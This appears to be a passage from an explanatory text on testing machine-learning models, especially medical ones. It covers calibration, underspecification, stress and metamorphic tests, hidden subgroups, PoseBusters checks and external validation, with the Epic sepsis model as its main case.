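A better test than calibration is hard to find. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true chances. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could pass by announcing those chances, so by the same minimax argument an ignorant forecaster can pass too. Checking calibration separately on even days, or on days after rain, doesn't help either. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, report that an ignorant forecaster can pass every such check that a computer could apply, all at once.

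Olszewski and Sandroni found that whether a test can catch an ignorant forecaster depends on what the forecaster must submit. If the tester sees only the daily forecasts and the weather, an ignorant forecaster can pass, even if the tester may wait as long as necessary before rejecting anyone. But some tests catch ignorant forecasters who must submit a complete theory on the first day, including predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". The tester can then use predictions about situations that have not arisen. Foster and Vohra warn that catching an ignorant forecaster this way can take an extremely long time.

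Other ways to keep an ignorant forecaster from passing are to limit its computing power or to compare it with a rival. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers quickly, and much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that. Some tests that compare forecasters reliably identify the informed one if there is one, but *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) shows that if all of them are ignorant, they can all pass.

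These results do not show that an ignorant model can pass a calibration check on an ordinary test set. The ignorant forecaster succeeds by seeing each outcome before making the next forecast and compensating for past errors. The X-ray model has to give all 2,000 probabilities without seeing any of the answers. If it gave 10% or 90% at random, about 10% of the patients in each group would have the disease, and the reliability diagram would show the miscalibration. The theorems also allow any sequence of outcomes, while testers normally draw their cases independently from one source. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knew that outcomes arose in this way could learn the chances almost perfectly from the data, without the forecaster.

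The theorems are more relevant to a system that, once deployed, adjusts its probabilities after every outcome. A good calibration record for such a system is weak evidence that it can distinguish between patients, so testers also need to measure how well it separates the sick from the healthy.

### When the disease is rarer

In Gopalan and Hu's definition, a model is calibrated under a particular distribution of cases, so the same model can be calibrated at one clinic and badly calibrated at another. Suppose that the X-ray model moves to a clinic where only 2% of patients have tuberculosis, instead of 10%, and that its sensitivity and specificity stay at 93% and 90%. Among 2,000 patients, the testers would expect:

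| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 200 | 40 |
| Diseased and flagged | 186 | 37 |
| Healthy and flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Share of flagged patients with the disease | 51% | 16% |

At the first clinic, about half of the flagged patients are ill. At the second, five out of six are healthy, although the model is exactly as good at telling the two kinds of patient apart. In general, if π is the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease),

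share of flagged patients with the disease = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The stated probabilities go wrong in the same way. A change of prevalence multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the new value of π/(1 − π) divided by the old one, here (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.18. An X-ray that correctly gets a probability of 82% at the first clinic should get only 46% at the second, and 25% becomes 6%. The makers can correct the probabilities with this formula if they know the new prevalence. But the correction is valid only if diseased patients' X-rays look the same at both clinics, and healthy patients' X-rays do too. This may not be true if one clinic's patients have earlier or milder disease.

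### When the inputs change

Images can also change in ways that no simple formula describes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell, and calibration got worse because the networks' confidence didn't fall as fast as their accuracy.

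Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated confidence on undistorted pictures, but its calibration error rose significantly as the pictures became more distorted. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated. The researchers used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come only from their size. In another experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were given pictures from a completely different collection, and most methods still produced confident answers.

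These networks are old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models. But developers still choose a correction using the data they have, which doesn't ensure that it fits other kinds of pictures. Later tests by Perez-Lebel and colleagues also showed that even a correction that works on average for the new pictures can leave large errors in opposite directions.

### Where errors cost most

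Whether a wrong probability does any harm depends on the decision. Let *a* be the cost of isolating a healthy patient and *m* the cost of sending an infectious one home. Isolating a patient is worthwhile if the expected cost of doing so, (1 − *p*)*a*, is no more than the expected cost of not doing so, *pm*. This gives the cut-off

*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *m*).

In the example of the 200 patients who all got 50%, the cut-off is 10% if *a* is 1 and *m* is 9. The doctor isolates everyone, 100 of them needlessly, for a total loss of 100. Knowing the true rates of 20% and 80% would not change the decision, because both are above the cut-off. If *a* is 3 and *m* is 7, the cut-off is 30%, and isolating everyone gives a loss of 300. A doctor who knew the true rates would send the 20% group home, missing 20 cases for a loss of 140, and isolate the 80% group, 20 of them needlessly, for a loss of 60. The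 model's failure to separate the groups therefore raises the total loss from 200 to 300.

Calibration also gives every patient the same weight, although an error can do more harm to some patients than to others. Suppose that 3% of the patients given a 10% probability of tuberculosis are children, and that 20% of those children have the disease. If 9.7% of the adults have it, the whole group is calibrated. The probability is almost exactly right for adults but half what it should be for children, for whom a missed case may well be most dangerous. To notice this, the makers would have to calculate the harm from errors separately for children.

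Even so, calibration is well worth checking before anyone acts on a model's probabilities. The doctor who believed the 50% expected 100 needless isolations among the 200 patients, and there were 100. Gopalan and Hu prove that if a model is calibrated, someone who knows only its stated probabilities can do no better than to act on them as if they were true. They also prove that if a model is miscalibrated, there is some decision for which taking its probabilities at face value is a mistake. Since the true probabilities would be calibrated in every group, a calibration failure in any group that is too large to be due to chance shows that some of the model's probabilities are wrong.

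A failed calibration check is not always a reason to discard a model. If a hospital uses the X-ray model only to decide which images a radiologist reads first, only the order of the images matters. Foster and Vohra give an example in which dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but one who predicts 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy day is far more useful despite being miscalibrated. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can read the 10% as 0% and the 90% as 100%.

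## Testing behaviour that the average score does not show

Accuracy and calibration are averages, so they show little about cases that are rare in the test set or missing from it. Even two models that the same team trained in the same way can differ widely on those cases.

### Equal scores, different models

A setting called the random seed determines the random numbers a neural network starts training with and the random order of its training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from another huge collection of pictures, and varied only the random start of its final training. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet pictures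 and on heavily distorted versions. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

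The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted its accuracy under any type of distortion, and its accuracy under one type hardly predicted its accuracy under another. BiT did much better on average, but its copies still differed.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. Some of these models are good and others bad, and which one the makers get depends on chance. A fault in the data is a different problem, as in their example of a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that gets the best possible score on such data has to use the ink, and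 will do worse where there is none.

The researchers found the same problem in a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of their final training, and measured each copy's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The AUC varied more between copies on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Results vary more on small sets, and there were only 287 of these photographs against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the researchers calculated that the difference in size alone would produce such a large gap in variation less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four known cameras and clearly different curves on the fifth, so testers who saw only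 a reliability diagram from the known cameras would have had no reason to prefer either copy.

### Choosing between models with similar scores

Suppose the makers of the invented X-ray model train five versions and release the one that scores half a point more than the others. That difference is well within sampling error, and the choice is effectively random with respect to how the model behaves on unusual X-rays. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that a score on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions. For example, if the birds in a collection of pictures are always in the countryside and the cars always in cities, a model can label the pictures correctly by recognising either the objects or the backgrounds. The data give no reason to prefer a model that recognises the objects, even though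 that is the model that will recognise a bird in a street.

This is consistent with the finding of Recht and colleagues that the ranking of ImageNet models hardly changed on new pictures. They compared models whose accuracy differed by up to 26 points, on new pictures much like the old ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost identical scores, on deliberately different pictures. A large difference in test scores is therefore still informative, but a tiny one is a poor reason to choose a model.

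To choose a model on better grounds, makers must add a requirement that the score does not cover. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this with models trained on records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced stage of cancer never improves a patient's chances. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both broke this rule, in different ways, despite learning from the same data. The researchers then surveyed doctors about which factors should push the prediction in only one direction, and trained models that had to obey the answers. These models performed as well as the unconstrained ones.

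That result supports a conjecture by D'Amour and colleagues that if the data allow many equally good models, makers should be able to require one with the right behaviour without losing accuracy. But if the doctors' expectations are wrong, the constraint would build their mistake into the model.

Because of underspecification, a copy retrained with the same data and settings may fail a test that the previous copy passed. Testers therefore also have to run their extra tests on the exact version that the makers will release. If the makers use the extra tests to choose between copies, they need fresh cases for the final measurement, just as they do with an ordinary test set.

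### Results for each group

The most direct extra test is to calculate the score separately for each kind of case. Suppose 10 of the 200 diseased patients in the invented test had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, which clinics use for people too ill to stand. If the model detected 6 of those 10 and 180 of the other 190, its overall sensitivity is still 93%. The 95% interval for 6 out of 10 is very wide, from 31% to 83%, but all of it lies below the required 90%.

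If the model's true sensitivity on the portable machine were also 93%, it would find six or fewer of ten patients in only about one of every 280 tests. This is strong evidence of a problem if the testers had decided beforehand to look at portable machines. If they had instead looked through 20 groups of ten patients, the chance of at least one group looking this bad by luck would be about 7%. In either case, they should collect more X-rays from portable machines before drawing a firm conclusion. They should also find out why the model fails, since the cause could be the machine's blurrier pictures or the other illnesses of patients who cannot stand.

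A good result in a small group is not very reassuring either. If the model had found all ten patients, the interval would have run from 72% to 100%.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Testers can only calculate a figure for portable machines if somebody recorded which machine took each picture. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the data contain important groups that nobody has labelled. One example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87 on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors usually insert to treat the condition.

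The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger, than on patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

Error auditing means looking for patterns among a model's mistakes. The auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to form one. Alternatively, an expert can list the important groups in advance and label every test case by group. This showed that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% had a sensitivity of only 90.0% for subtle fractures. But the expert may not think of every group that matters, and labelling the cases takes a long time.

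Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a program to cluster X-rays that the model represented similarly. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. A person inspecting the two clusters could well have noticed the difference. But on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known groups.

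Researchers still have no dependable way to find such groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging do not always match the information available to developers, such as age or sex. Clustering can miss failures too, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), because it relies on the network's internal description of each image, and training encourages networks to leave out irrelevant variation. A slight difference in how a clinic takes its X-rays could therefore cause errors without showing up in the clusters.

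### Changing one thing at a time

In a stress test, testers choose or alter inputs to probe one behaviour, instead of waiting for unusual cases to turn up in their data. D'Amour and colleagues did this with pixelated pictures. Testers may not need accepted answers if they compare the model's outputs for the original and altered versions of each input.

A rule for such a comparison is called a metamorphic relation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the idea to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, who wanted to test programs without a test oracle. A tester who doesn't know the square of a large number still knows that the program must give the same square for its negative. In general, if *x* and *x*′ are two inputs and *f* is the program, the relation has the form

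if *x* and *x*′ are related in a stated way, then *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) must be related in a stated way.

For the X-ray model, one relation could be that making an image 5% brighter must not change whether the model flags it. The test would go like this:

1. Radiologists confirm on a sample of images that 5% more brightness neither hides disease nor creates the appearance of it.
2. The testers take 5,000 X-rays from the clinics, with or without accepted answers, and make a brighter copy of each.
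3. They run the model on all 10,000 images and count the pairs in which it flags only one version.

Suppose the testers find 150 pairs in which the model gives different outputs for two images of the same patient. One output in each pair must be wrong, so the testers know of at least 150 errors in 10,000 outputs without paying for any laboratory tests.

The testers do not know which output in a failed pair is wrong, or how many errors the test missed. A pair passes if the model misses a patient in both versions, so a model that never flags anybody would pass every time. The relation also depends on the radiologists' judgement in the first step, because a much brighter image might hide a faint shadow. Some relations are true but not useful. Mirroring an image does not change whether the patient has tuberculosis, but the clinics will never send the model a mirrored image, so a failure there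 would not matter much.

Changes of this kind can also show what a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records by moving each patient's records to a different time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should make little difference to a model that relies only on patients' physical condition, although the researchers acknowledge that this is only approximately true, since kidney function varies somewhat during the day. The model's performance fell, and by different amounts in copies that differed only in their seed or in one component. Two copies with different seeds changed many of their decisions, mostly about different patients.

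Metamorphic relations are well suited to testing language models because testers can produce altered text with little effort. Terragni and his group collected 191 relations from earlier research. One example is that rewording a question should not change the answer. They programmed 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and for one relation they did so in 80%. But when the researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Causes of the false alarms included rewordings that changed the meaning, pairs of answers that were both acceptable, and errors by the program that judged whether two answers meant the same thing.

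All three models are old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones. The share of false alarms may change less in newer models, because it comes partly from the ambiguity of language. Terragni suggests that developers write five to ten relations for their own system, run them after every change to the model or the prompt, and watch whether the failure rate rises. This works even with some false alarms, as long as their number stays roughly constant.

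### A table of abilities and tests

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is a method for drawing up such tests for language software. The testers make a table with a row for each ability the software needs, such as understanding negation, and a column for each of three types of test. For a program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable, the tests could include these:

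| Type of test | What the testers do | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | They write simple sentences, such as "I don't like the food". | It rates them as unfavourable. |
| Invariance | They replace "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a review. | It gives the same rating. |
| Directional expectation | They add "The service was awful" to a review. | It does not give a more favourable rating. |

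Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations. Minimum functionality tests need known answers, but they use cases so simple that nobody would dispute the answers. Testers can produce hundreds of cases from one template by replacing "like" and "food" with other words. D'Amour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language programs can fail after a spelling mistake or an irrelevant change of words.

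Empty cells in the table also show testers what they have not tried. The makers of the X-ray model could draw up a similar table, with rows for image quality, the patient's position, medical devices and other lung diseases. But such a table cannot reveal missing tests for an ability that nobody thought to list.

### A fracture that anyone could see

The hip-fracture model that was weak on subtle fractures was later examined much more thoroughly. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) compared it with five radiologists on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The model also had higher sensitivity and specificity than any doctor in the study. Separate results by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming.

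A radiologist looked at all ten of the model's errors. Cases with abnormal bones were overrepresented, so the researchers searched all 400 X-rays and found six such cases, all with Paget's disease or severe hip deformities. The model was wrong on half of them, compared with 2.5% of the full set. It had also missed a fracture in which the broken parts had clearly moved apart, a mistake a doctor would be unlikely to make. Nobody had expected a model that beats radiologists to miss a fracture that is obvious to a person, so there was no written requirement that it find them.

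The 50% is weak evidence about the true error rate, because it rests on three errors and the researchers chose the group after seeing them. They accept this, and say that an audit is meant to find possible dangers, which others can then test properly. A minimum functionality test would probably not have revealed the missed fracture. In the earlier study, the model found all but one of 228 severely displaced fractures, so a set of 30 such cases would have contained the one it missed only about 13% of the time. The same examination included X-rays from Stanford University. The AUC on these was 0.980, but the model's sensitivity at the same cut-off fell from 95.5% to 75.0%.

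### Molecules that cannot exist

A drug usually works by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Programs for molecular docking predict its pose, meaning its position and shape in the pocket. Researchers usually judge a predicted pose by its RMSD (root-mean-square deviation) from the pose found by experiment:

RMSD = √[(1/*n*) × the sum of *dᵢ*²],

where *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i*, and *n* is the number of atoms. They commonly count a prediction as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. A molecule can therefore pass this test with atoms out of place by more than the length of a bond.

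In *PoseBusters*, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) examined five learned models whose makers claimed, based on RMSD, to outperform conventional docking programs. The researchers wrote 18 checks that any real molecule in a pocket should pass. For instance, bond lengths must be within 25% of the normal range, certain rings must be flat, and no more than 7.5% of the molecule's volume may overlap with the protein. They set the limits so that nearly all the experimentally determined poses in their two test collections passed.

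On a popular test collection, the learned model DiffDock appeared to be the best by RMSD alone. When poses also had to pass the checks, two conventional programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina, did better. These programs have much of the physics built in. For example, they bend a molecule only at bonds that can rotate, and they penalise collisions with the protein. The learned models had to pick up such rules from examples, and they could achieve a good RMSD without doing so. On 308 newer cases not in the models' training data, the conventional programs were better even by RMSD alone.

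Later developers have started to write some of these rules into their systems. According to *OMTRA* (2025), AlphaFold 3 lowers the rank of poses in which atoms collide or the molecule has the wrong handedness. But in *PMO-Dock* (2026), only 55.7% of 1,335 newly designed molecules with very good docking scores passed all the checks. When researchers used the same docking program on the 308 known molecules, 77.3% passed. The docking program therefore causes some of the failures, but the gap suggests that searching for high scores also favours molecules with implausible poses.

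### How much of a specification these tests rebuild

A rule such as "these rings are flat" or "5% more brightness does not change the flag" is one line of a partial specification, the kind Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write. Testers can check such a rule on any number of new cases, but not on every possible input.

A wrong output can also satisfy every rule. For example, a perfectly formed molecule may be in the wrong part of the pocket. *OMTRA* therefore counts a docked pose as valid only if it passes all the checks and lies within 2 ångströms of the reference. Using both tests excludes some wrong outputs that either test alone would let through.

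The checks themselves need testing too. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) describes accurate poses that fail the PoseBusters checks on distance and overlap because they correctly show a bond with an ion. Other checks may be impossible to fail. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) reports results on 22 checks, but six concerned water and helper molecules that were absent from the test structures, so every pose passed those six. To interpret the number of checks a model passed, a reader needs to know how many it could have failed.

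The version of PoseBusters used in that work also checks that certain other rings are not flat. The 2023 list had no such check, although chemists have long known that these rings are puckered. Somebody had to think of adding it, just as a developer has to think of the requirements a prompt leaves out. Researchers' attention is also uneven. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing learned models, of which 93 dealt mainly with correctness and robustness, and only a few with privacy, efficiency or interpretability.

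D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so a model that passes ten tests may still fail the eleventh. No list of tests can be complete, because a list that excluded every wrong output would be a full specification, which nobody can write for these tasks. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend that testers learn to build tests for each application rather than rely on a standard set. The makers of the X-ray model would start with the errors that doctors fear most, and add a test for portable machines once they had seen the model miss four patients out of ten.

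## Testing where and when the model will be used

The hip-fracture model's sensitivity was about 20 points lower on X-rays from Stanford University. Testing it on more X-rays from the original hospital could not have revealed this drop. Testers can find such problems only by external validation, which means measuring a model on data from another place, population or time.

### Planning an external validation

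The makers of the invented X-ray model would look for clinics that supplied no training data and that differ in ways likely to affect its results, such as the type of machine, the share of children, or how ill patients are when they arrive. Several clinics are better than one large one, because testers can't measure how much results vary between clinics by using only one. At each clinic, the testers would include every eligible patient over a fixed period after the training data end, preferably a whole year, since people cough for different reasons in winter and summer. They would fix the model and its cut-off beforehand, since adjusting the cut-off to a clinic's results would turn that clinic's cases into development data.

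Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At a clinic where 2% of patients have tuberculosis, finding 100 diseased patients requires testing about 5,000 patients. This is a minimum, since even with 200 diseased X-rays the model's sensitivity was uncertain by several percentage points either way. To make a claim about each clinic, makers need enough cases from each one.

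Many validation studies emphasise the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every stated probability would leave the AUC unchanged, although doctors who isolate patients above a fixed probability would then isolate far fewer. Testers should therefore also report sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off that the clinics will use, and check calibration. Two numbers summarise the calibration of a model at a new site:

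- The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of outcomes that occurred, divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. If it is 0.65, only 65 patients had the outcome for every 100 that the model predicted.
- The calibration slope is the number by which Platt scaling would multiply the log odds. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme.

For a warning system, testers should also measure how many alerts staff must answer for each true case, how early the alerts come, and how many patients get no usable output.

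### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

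Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

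Much of the gap came from the reference standard. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising cases clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

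Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the choice of cut-off can't explain the low AUC, which covers all cut-offs. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Wong, Otles and colleagues had used the same 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, as evidence of how little the model added to the doctors' own judgement. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, about 38 for each of these patients.

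Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions another defence, that Epic's system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis in a sample of 11,500 patients. That association alone doesn't establish that using the system lowers mortality. Even if it does, the model may still predict poorly, for instance if the benefit comes from alerts making staff more attentive.

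Another Michigan study, from 2024, measured how the model's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the patient data reflect doctors' suspicions. For example, the original model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

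Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier external validations, so a buyer who read only one of them could have concluded that the model was no better than chance or that it predicted sepsis well.

### A second version, tested at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals train on their own records, instead of using the same coefficients everywhere as the old one did. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the switch to the new version. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

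| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score for 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the measured AUCs were consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which ran silently in the background, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

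A hospital that copies another's cut-off may catch fewer cases than it expects. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this left 70% of the sepsis cases (last column). The model flagged 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

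Even with the new version, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a good external validation never justifies calling a model "validated", because patients and measurements vary between places and over time.

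Researchers tested models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres, and every model had a higher AUC at the specialist centres. A model's AUC can also fall because a hospital's patients are more alike. When researchers tested 104 models for heart disease on new data, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike.

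How measurements are taken can matter as much as which patients they come from. Another model for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split of its own data. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched the patients with and without fractures on age, pain and similar factors, and to 0.52, barely above chance, when they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order. A model that learned from rough blood-pressure readings may even do worse with careful ones, because the same reading no longer means the same thing.

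The clearest example of change over time is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over ten years in Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

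No evidence can guarantee how a model will perform in the future, but Van Calster and colleagues do not reject all evidence for that reason. They accept that consistently good results from dozens of varied places would be important and reassuring, but object to treating one favourable study as a certificate. They even question whether journals should require an external validation with every new model, because researchers may then choose a place where the result is good.

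Buyers need to know where, when and on whom a model was tested, and how much the results varied. A model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 had an average observed-to-expected ratio of 0.65 across 24 groups of patients, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect at a new site, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model could therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many, so the average is of little use there. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it, so buyers should ask for the right to run it on their own patients' records before they commit.

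### Which changes are visible without new labels

The general term for a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it meets in use is distribution shift. Let *x* be the input and *y* the true answer. The probability of a case can be written in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*).

Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

| What changes | Example with the X-ray model | What testers can see without accepted answers |
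|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(*x*) | A clinic buys a machine that takes darker pictures. | They can usually see it by comparing the images, machines and patients' ages with those in the test set. |
| How common the outcome is, P(*y*) | Tuberculosis falls from 10% of patients to 2%. | They see the share of flagged patients fall from 18% to 12%, but something else could have caused this. |
| How inputs relate to outcomes, P(*y* given *x*) | A new lung disease produces the same shadows as tuberculosis. | They may see more flags, but can't tell from the images that the flags are wrong. |

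These kinds of change can overlap. When tuberculosis becomes rarer, both the mix of images and the chance that a patient with a given image is ill change, as in the earlier example of the second clinic. If the X-rays of diseased patients and those of healthy patients each look the same as before, testers can estimate the new prevalence from the share of flagged patients, using the same Rogan–Gladen formula as for an automated grader. But they need some new accepted answers to confirm that assumption.

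The presence or absence of a visible shift doesn't prove whether a model still works. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, describes how alerts from Epic's original sepsis model jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled operations. Counting alerts was enough to detect the change, but finding out how many of the extra alerts were false required determining which patients had sepsis.

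### Weather that nobody has seen before

Researchers can test learned weather models against far more reference data than medical ones, because weather is recorded every day. They train many of these models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three such models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the leading physics-based forecast from the European weather centre. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperatures on land more accurately than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three models did better than HRES on wind.

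The researchers then looked only at records, which they defined as values beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each location and time counted separately. HRES was more accurate on these records than all three learned models at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

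But testing only on record-breaking events rewards a model that always exaggerates, because false alarms on ordinary days don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked false alarms, and compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had predicted a record. HRES still performed better.

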